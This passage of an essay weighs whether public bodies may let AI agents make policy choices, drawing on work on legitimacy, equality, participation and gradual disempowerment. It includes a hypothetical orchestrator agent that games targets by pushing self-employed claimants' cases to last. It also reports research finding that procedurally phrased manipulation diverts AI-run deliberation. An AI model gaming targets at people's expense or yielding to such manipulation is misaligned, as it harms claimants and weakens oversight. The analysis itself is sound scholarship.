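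This reply works better for case decisions than for policy choices. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, so auditors can in principle test the sage's accuracy, but they can't test whether preventing a wrong decision is worth 400 days of waiting or 500. A stated reason is also useful even if it did not cause the decision, because a defendant can challenge it on appeal, and a minister who defends a policy badly can lose a vote.

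Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense, so critics need a different basis for calling algocracy illegitimate. This is a serious problem for the opacity objection to rule by an algorithm alone. It matters less when a public body uses AI agents, because the body keeps its duties. The benefit office still has to give reasons for a refusal, even if its agents have no such duty.

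### Explanations that leave people dependent

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations can shift power towards the state and experts, even though more explanation seems to be the answer to opacity.

Pamuk examines counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. These explanations help people get what they want, but they also give the state power over how people live. For example, a child-protection system might tell parents to be on time for appointments, stop drinking or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even though they couldn't check whether the advice made sense. Whoever designed the system would also have chosen which of many possible changes to recommend.

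Publishing the technical details would still leave most citizens and officials unable to understand a model's structure and parameters, so they would depend on AI experts from private companies, whom the public can't hold to account. Danaher similarly objects that human review of algorithms would force citizens and courts to rely on the few people able to understand the system, and those people would become a new elite.

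Pamuk proposes that governments justify the whole system instead, in terms the public can understand and by standards political institutions have set. One of the paper's examples is an American policy announced in March 2025, under which the State Department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support of terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, without showing the students the evidence. The public could not have determined whether the policy was fair, or who was responsible for its mistakes, from a list of the phrases the tool treated as suspicious.

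The criticism of counterfactual explanations is weaker when they only correct a fact. The woman whose date the intake agent reversed would benefit from learning that the result depended on that date, and she would not have to change how she lives. For policy choices, Pamuk's proposal is better. Under it, the benefit office would publish the number of days it had used, the reason for choosing it, the official who approved it, and the groups that gain and lose. An expert would still have to check the forecasts, but that could be an auditor working for parliament rather than the supplier.

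### Being right and having the right to decide

Even if the agents choose the best plan and everyone understands why, a claimant could still ask what gives the agents, or the office that uses them, the right to choose. The political philosopher David Estlund raised this problem about epistocracy, rule by those who know most. The argument for epistocracy, as Danaher sets it out, is that some political outcomes are better than others, that some people are better at identifying them, and that decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people have power. Estlund objects that knowing more does not by itself give anyone authority, and that a way of governing also has to be justifiable to the people under it by reasons they can understand.

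Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that you aren't entitled to take over a friend's finances, even if you would manage the money better and want only what is best for your friend. Similarly, a system's accuracy, efficiency and fairness are relevant to how power is used, but they don't determine who should have it.

They take this distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar, whose *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) is mainly about search engines, social media and other systems that connect people. He doesn't want to eliminate the power of such systems, but he argues that its use is proper only if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. A public body could apply the same three tests to its agents. Even if the instrumental case succeeds completely, it mainly helps to meet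 the first test.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways in which an automated system could gain authority. One is consent, which must be informed and voluntary. A disability claimant usually has only one benefit office to apply to, so agreeing to its terms is hardly voluntary. Poorer people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so consent works best for services that people can easily do without.

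Another is public reason, which they take from John Rawls. It requires the state to justify its basic rules by reasons that no reasonable person would reject, such as the equal rights of citizens. These reasons are too general to settle most details of an automated system. In Stone and Mittelstadt's example, a system predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and reasonable people disagree about how to balance the risk of jailing someone harmless against the risk of releasing someone dangerous. They would probably disagree about the benefit office's three plans too.

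They are more optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which people have equal influence over who gets power. It can work even when people disagree about the right answer, but it doesn't guarantee a good one. Public approval of a system is not enough, because people may be mistaken about whether it meets the conditions for legitimate power. People also become reluctant to question institutions they rely on every day.

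If democratic authorisation is enough, a legislature could vote to let agents make some policy choices, much as legislatures have let central banks set interest rates. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, describes the British rule against delegation as permissive in practice, although he doubts that it can cope with algorithmic decisions. The authority objection therefore rules out only delegation that has not been approved by someone with the right to approve it, such as when a supplier's engineer chooses the office's fraud threshold. A valid authorisation would have to state which choices the agents may make and within what limits, and the legislature would have to be able to withdraw it.

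### Policies that nobody chose

A legislature can't set limits on a choice it doesn't know anyone is making. When several agents work together, the way they settle conflicts between their instructions may create a policy, even if officials approved every instruction.

Suppose the eligibility agent must decide 90% of claims within 30 days. The fraud-check agent must not clear a claim until it has confirmed the claimant's income for each of the past 12 months. Confirming income takes about 45 days for self-employed people, who make up 8% of claimants. The orchestrator is instructed to resolve conflicts in whichever way meets the most targets. It starts leaving self-employed people's claims until last, because the office can meet the 90% target without them. Their average wait rises to 75 days.

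The office now has a policy under which 8,000 people a month wait longest because they are self-employed. No official chose it, and no agent considered whether it was fair. If a tribunal demanded a justification, an agent could write one, but it would be invented after the fact.

This differs from the opacity that Danaher describes, in which a system has grounds for its output that people can't understand. Here, even if the trace showed every step by which the practice arose, there would still be no reason why self-employed people ought to wait longer. Better methods of explaining models would not supply a reason, just as they can't supply a ground for refusal when a majority of a committee has rejected each ground. The authority objection is also harder to answer, because nobody submitted the policy for approval.

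The law isn't well suited to this either. *The contractual vacuum* (2026) argues that traditional administrative law depends on the decision-maker holding the record and the reasons, but that AI from outside suppliers spreads the basis of a decision across vendors, data systems and software updates. In the example, a court could collect everything from every supplier and still not find the reason for the decision.

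### The comparison with human bureaucracies

Human offices also produce policies that nobody chose. Clerks with a 30-day target may put difficult claims at the bottom of the pile, and after a year self-employed people wait longest there too. If the head of the office then defends the practice, the reasons may be as invented as an agent's. Sætra argues that an AI technocracy only has to be better than the present system, not ideal. In reply to a similar argument, Danaher says that people's existing dependence on experts is a compromise they should try to overcome, and that technology may make that dependence worse.

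The comparison holds for how such policies arise, since in both cases separate people or agents respond sensibly to conflicting targets, but it is weaker for how the policies get challenged and how uniformly they apply. A clerk who talks to self-employed claimants every day may notice that they are in trouble and complain to a manager, a union or a newspaper. Agents might flag the pattern if officials told them to look for it, but an office can't count on one objecting unprompted. Clerks also differ, so some self-employed people would get a quick decision, whereas an orchestrator could apply the practice to all 8,000 at once.

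In other ways the agents are easier to govern. An office can test them on simulated claims before using them, search their traces for the practice, and perhaps end it by changing one instruction, whereas changing the habits of several hundred clerks could take months. Agents may therefore produce fewer lasting unchosen policies than people do, but only if someone looks for those policies.

The benefit office could look for problems by comparing waiting times and refusal rates for different groups every month. If it made 50 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get two or three false alarms a month. If it investigated only differences that appeared two months in a row, and chance differences were independent from month to month, it would get about one false alarm every eight months. But some people would wait longer before the office noticed a real problem.

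When the office finds a real pattern, it should treat the pattern as a proposal that an official or the legislature, depending on its importance, must adopt or reject. Whoever adopts it must give a reason and answer for it. This comes too late for the people who have already waited 75 days, and a busy official may approve whatever the agents are doing. The practice should therefore end unless someone is willing to defend it in public.

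## Objections from equality, participation and loss of public power

If an official openly adopts a practice of handling self-employed people's claims last, and gives good reasons for it, the people who wait can still object that they had no say. Such objections concern people's standing as citizens, and they apply even when a policy is sensible, well explained and lawful.

### Equality between rulers and ruled

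The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that political rule threatens to make people inferior to others with whom they should stand as equals. He calls this the subordination complaint, as Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, explains. Philip Pettit's related idea is domination, which means living under someone's uncontrolled power to interfere with your choices. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes, since the slave still depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares the two ideals and notes that Kolodny wants the first to replace the second. Applied to AI agents, both lead to much the same argument:

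1. Being ruled is compatible with equality only if everyone has an equal opportunity to influence the rules.
2. Citizens have no such opportunity when AI agents make policy choices.
3. Citizens are then ruled by the agents, or by whoever controls them.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, reply that automation can make people more equal. A police officer who decides whether suspicion is "reasonable" enough for a search has power over the person searched, even if the officer uses it well. A machine, they argue, has no will of its own, so it can't dominate anyone or be anyone's social superior. Kolodny himself accepts that people can be equal because none of them has any influence, as in a lottery for military service. He also writes favourably of inherited laws, since the dead are nobody's superiors. Sparks and Jayaram defend automation only on the conditions that elected representatives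 or their delegates introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept.

Müller answers that automation limits how people use power over others but does not remove that power. In the benefit office, officials and suppliers choose the agents' objectives, update the model and decide when to switch it off, while a self-employed claimant can do none of this. Sparks and Jayaram's reply also assumes that a legislature has already made the rules and that people can learn them in advance, so it is much weaker when agents choose the rules.

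Sparks and Jayaram see a further problem that their own conditions don't solve. People can criticise an automated system, but it makes no sense to blame or resent it. An official who refuses a claim is exposed to the claimant's anger, which gives the claimant a little influence in return. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that equality may require this influence. The equality objection is therefore compatible with some delegation, provided citizens have an equal vote on who sets the objectives and can confront a person about the results.

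### What people learn by taking part

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens can get better policies only by persuading one another, however long it takes. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she rejects proposals that require blind deference to majorities, experts or randomly selected citizens. In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont criticises "expertocratic shortcuts", which would give more power to those who know more. Deferring to an AI system that outperformed the experts would be the same kind of shortcut.

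König and Wenzelburger (2020), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, argue that participation is hard to replace because an algorithm searches for the best way to reach a given goal, whereas democratic politics has to work out what the goals should be. Views of gender roles, for example, changed greatly over the last century, and a system trained on people's earlier opinions would have had no correct answer to learn from. If people form their political views partly by arguing with others, an agent that acts before they have done so must either guess their views or decide for them.

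One reply is that hardly anyone takes part in most policy choices now. A citizen who spent one hour on each of 1,000 choices a year would need 25 working weeks. People already rely on parties, unions and newspapers instead, and few would mind losing the chance to discuss how long a doctor's report stays valid. If agents settled such details, citizens might have more time for questions they care about.

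This reply shows that people can't take part in everything, but it doesn't identify which choices they can safely give up. A technical detail can become a political issue once people discover whom it harms. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) distinguishes political deference from informational deference. Citizens can, for example, trust an agent's forecast of waiting times and still insist on deciding who should wait. König and Wenzelburger similarly accept algorithms for choosing the means to a settled goal, if comparable decisions come up often enough to learn from. The participation objection is strongest when agents choose the goals or when citizens can't reopen a delegated choice.

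### A state that needs fewer people

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, do the work and carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states may become less responsive to citizens if AI removes this need. It compares such states with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their taxpayers. A government in this position has less reason to make concessions to voters and loses less by restricting civil liberties. Elections and oversight boards might continue but have little control over the systems that carry out policy. The paper also says AI could bring enormous benefits to government, which is partly why a state might keep adopting it.

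Suppose a minister secretly orders the benefit office to stop paying people who joined a protest. If 400 clerks have to carry out the order and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. If five officials run the office with AI agents, the chance falls to 5%. A large staff is an unreliable check, because real clerks influence one another and officials in Australia and the Netherlands carried out harmful schemes for years, but it is still harder to keep a secret among 400 people than among five.

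The best reply is that citizens' power doesn't depend only on their usefulness to the state. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the comparison with oil states by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the last two.

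However, Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so its example mainly suggests that strong institutions should come first. Pensioners' votes protect them only because officials, police and courts act on election results. If a few people controlled agents doing all those jobs, the votes would offer less protection. The token-tax proposal is at least right that timing matters, since under it governments would tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

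Automating one benefit office would barely change the balance of power, but automating tax collection, policing and the courts could change it a great deal, and a government may automate them one office at a time. Giovanola, writing for Spain's IE University, warns of a gradual democratic decline that "presents itself as convenience and efficiency". Nobody can say how likely this is, because no state has yet replaced enough of its staff to test the prediction.

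### Giving every citizen an agent

One proposal, "augmented democracy", tries to meet the first two objections by using more agents. César Hidalgo introduced the idea in 2018. Each citizen would have a personal AI agent, with information about their views, that could advise them or vote for them. The agents could choose policy by policy, whereas people voting in elections have to choose among parties' whole programmes.

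In his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested whether language models can predict such choices. He used data from a website that showed visitors pairs of proposals from candidates' programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election and asked which they preferred. In the data, 267 people made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. He fine-tuned (further trained) six models on data from half of the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

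The models were right about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They usually did better than a simple rule that everyone prefers proposals from their own side's candidate. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where that rule is no help. This part of the thesis first appeared in 2024, and the models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old. Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could interview the person.

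An agent that is right 75% of the time would cast about 25 of every 100 votes against its principal's wishes. The models in this test had no data on people's previous choices, so two people with the same recorded characteristics would get the same prediction, however much they disagreed. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' predictions in more than 30% of cases.

Prediction errors matter less for estimating what a whole population wants, because many of them cancel out. Gudiño-Rosero compared estimates of each proposal's popularity with the full results. When the estimates used choices from only 5% of participants, adding a model's predictions raised the match from about 0.30 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

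But errors don't cancel out if one side's agents make them more often. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people better than those without a college education. Suppose 55% of citizens support a proposal and their agents vote correctly 70% of the time, while opponents' agents vote correctly 77% of the time. The proposal would get 49% of the agents' votes and lose. To win, it would need the support of more than 57% of citizens. Some citizens' votes would in effect count for less, even though each citizen would have one agent and one vote.

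### Whether accurate agents would be enough

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object on several grounds to having AI agents represent voters, even if the agents work well. They concede that politicians often represent people badly and that an agent might follow a voter's preferences more faithfully.

People who lose a vote need a reason to accept the result. Everyone can understand a majority vote, but nobody can properly inspect or reproduce a compromise written by a language model, or be sure that no one manipulated it. Supporters of agents could answer that the agents should vote and officials should count the votes, which would make the count transparent, but a citizen may still not know why their own agent voted as it did. The agents would also be targets for manipulation. Gudiño-Rosero tested text designed to divert AI-run deliberation and found that attacks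 phrased as rational or procedural arguments worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics.

Lazar and Manuali also argue that nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent. Gudiño-Rosero similarly fears that people who trust their agents may stop trying to understand what they are voting for. He thinks people should control how the agents are built, how they interpret information and how anyone uses their output, instead of just approving the result. He does not recommend handing political decisions to autonomous AI. An agent that explains a proposal and suggests a vote would avoid much of the objection, but would save the citizen less time.

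Another objection is that these systems treat preferences as fixed. Lazar and Manuali accept that repeated interviews would let people update their views, but people also change their minds by meeting those who disagree with them. Agents that work from existing opinions may also miss new ideas. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and instead use them to help citizens find information, follow debates in another language and have better discussions online.

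Agents can also present opposing views without claiming to represent anyone. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents play people affected by a policy and debate it. If they can't agree, the system reports the disagreement and the reasons for each position. The developers warn that using the system does not amount to consulting the population. The benefit office could use such a tool to learn that self-employed people might object to a rule, and then ask some of them whether they do.

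### An experiment with 746 people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind ran a preregistered experiment on how people feel about being represented by an agent. They recruited Americans through an online platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They excluded 68 people who failed an attention check, leaving 746.

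Each participant took part in three processes in random order. In every one, the task was to divide a budget among four priorities on a randomly chosen AI safety topic, such as privacy:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- In representation by agents, an agent interviewed the participant and then joined the debate on their behalf.
- In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any debate, also using mock interviews with four invented people.

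At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, representation by agents at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The last column shows how far representation by agents closed the gap between the single AI and direct discussion.

| Measure | Discussion over single AI | Agents over single AI | Discussion over agents | Gap closed |
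|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 58% |
| Satisfaction after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 68% |
| Satisfaction during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.30 | 0.25 | No significant difference | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues give the 68% and 82% figures in their summary. The other two percentages follow from their effect sizes and are less favourable to the agents. The direct comparison is arguably the most relevant measure of satisfaction, because participants made it after trying all three processes.

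Everyone else in the "direct" discussion was an AI agent, so the experiment did not compare representation by agents with a discussion among people. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other humans, they were evenly split over whether they would prefer it to representation by agents. Some participants felt they had lost control, and one said, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

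The results cast some doubt on the claim that representation by agents keeps people from changing their minds. Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after representation by agents. However, some of this change may come from people answering the same question inconsistently, and none of the change after representation came from meeting a person who disagreed.

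Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 debates among agents representing invented people. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they spoke later, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. This is a problem for equality, because citizens who could afford a better model, or knew how to instruct it, might have more power. In the study with real participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate the system in this way.

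In an earlier round of 1,000 simulated debates, agents were asked to write a policy in ordinary language. Every debate ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. This supports Lazar and Manuali's suspicion that a vaguely worded statement can hide disagreement. The researchers then switched to budgets because more money for one priority meant less for another.

### Whether people accept AI-made policy

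Surveys have found a sizeable minority in favour of AI in government. In a 2019 IE University survey on digital technology, which covered 2,576 people in eight European countries, 25% favoured "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country", according to Gudiño-Rosero. König and Wenzelburger report about 30% in Germany and the Netherlands, but describe these people as willing to see machines replace politicians. That goes further than the quoted wording, which doesn't specify how many decisions an AI would make or who could overrule it. König and Wenzelburger also point out that the answers may reflect dissatisfaction with politicians rather than trust in machines.

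People seem more willing to share power with AI than to hand it over. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. Participants were more open to AI on technical questions, though they still preferred human experts. Support in real elections has been weaker. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" candidacy won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022, though voters may have rejected the candidate or the campaign as much as the idea of an AI mayor.

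Most of this evidence is several years old, and none of it can show that AI-made policy is legitimate. It measures acceptance, meaning people's willingness to go along with a decision, whether or not anyone had the right to impose it. If 60% of people accept a system, that alone doesn't explain why the other 40% must obey it. A tax can also be legitimate even if most people dislike it. The fairness ratings in Anthis and colleagues' experiment also measure acceptance, and participants gave them after a budgeting exercise, not after losing a benefit. Acceptance still matters in practice, because people are more likely to appeal against or evade a system they distrust.

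### Controls that could make delegation democratic

The most basic control is for the legislature to approve a system's purpose. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues that a public body should need specific legislation before it uses predictive technology, with less demanding requirements for minor uses. For the benefit office, the law could state how the agents should weigh waiting times against wrong decisions, and list the choices officials must make themselves. This responds directly to the equality objection because citizens elect the people who set the objectives. But legislators often approve long bills without examining every detail, and a vague objective such as "improve efficiency" would leave most of the policy to the agents.

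To enforce the limits, Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes a supervisor separate from the executive. The proposal is based on the Chinese political thinker Sun Yat-sen's idea of an independent branch of government that can audit and censure officials, a version of which Taiwan has adopted. A more modest option is an agency whose board members the legislature appoints and can remove only for good cause. The supervisor could restrict or stop a system. This would help against the concentration of power that worries Kulveit and colleagues, if the supervisor had enough expert staff and did not depend on the same suppliers.

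Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear evidence and discuss a question, could involve the public more directly. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests one assembly to set the general purposes a country may use AI for, a successor that meets regularly, and others for areas such as social care. Members would examine values and question experts, so they wouldn't have to choose technical settings.

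Lafont's objection applies here too, because everyone outside the assembly would have to defer to its members. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the assumption behind such assemblies that democracy can do without struggles over power. *To Democratize Algorithms* argues that participation won't protect oppressed groups unless they gain real power to resist harmful systems. Random selection can also miss small groups. An assembly of 150 people has a 22% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Organisers can reserve places, but then someone has to decide which groups get them. An assembly would probably do most good by publishing recommendations that the legislature must debate and answer, while the final decision stays with representatives whom everyone can vote out.

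An expiry date on the agents' authority to make policy choices would make the legislature reconsider the delegation even if nobody had complained. That authority might end a year after each general election unless the new legislature renewed it. Each government could then change the objectives, and citizens could make the system an election issue. Renewal could become a formality, so the supervisor should publish evidence of who has gained and lost before each vote. The term shouldn't be too short, because an office can't plan if its rules may expire every few months.

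The legislature should also be able to reverse the delegation before it expires, by an ordinary majority and without the supplier's consent. Where agents represent individual citizens, each person should be able to withdraw their agent and vote for themselves. These rights are of little use if nobody can take over the work. According to Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Kentucky withdrew an error-prone automated fraud-detection system, but social work there remained automated and its staff less skilled. If the benefit office kept 100 trained officials and each claim took an hour, they could decide about 16,000 of the 100,000 claims that arrive each month. The law should therefore require the office to keep enough trained staff, to maintain a simpler system that can handle the remaining claims, and to practise the changeover. This would reduce the savings from automation.
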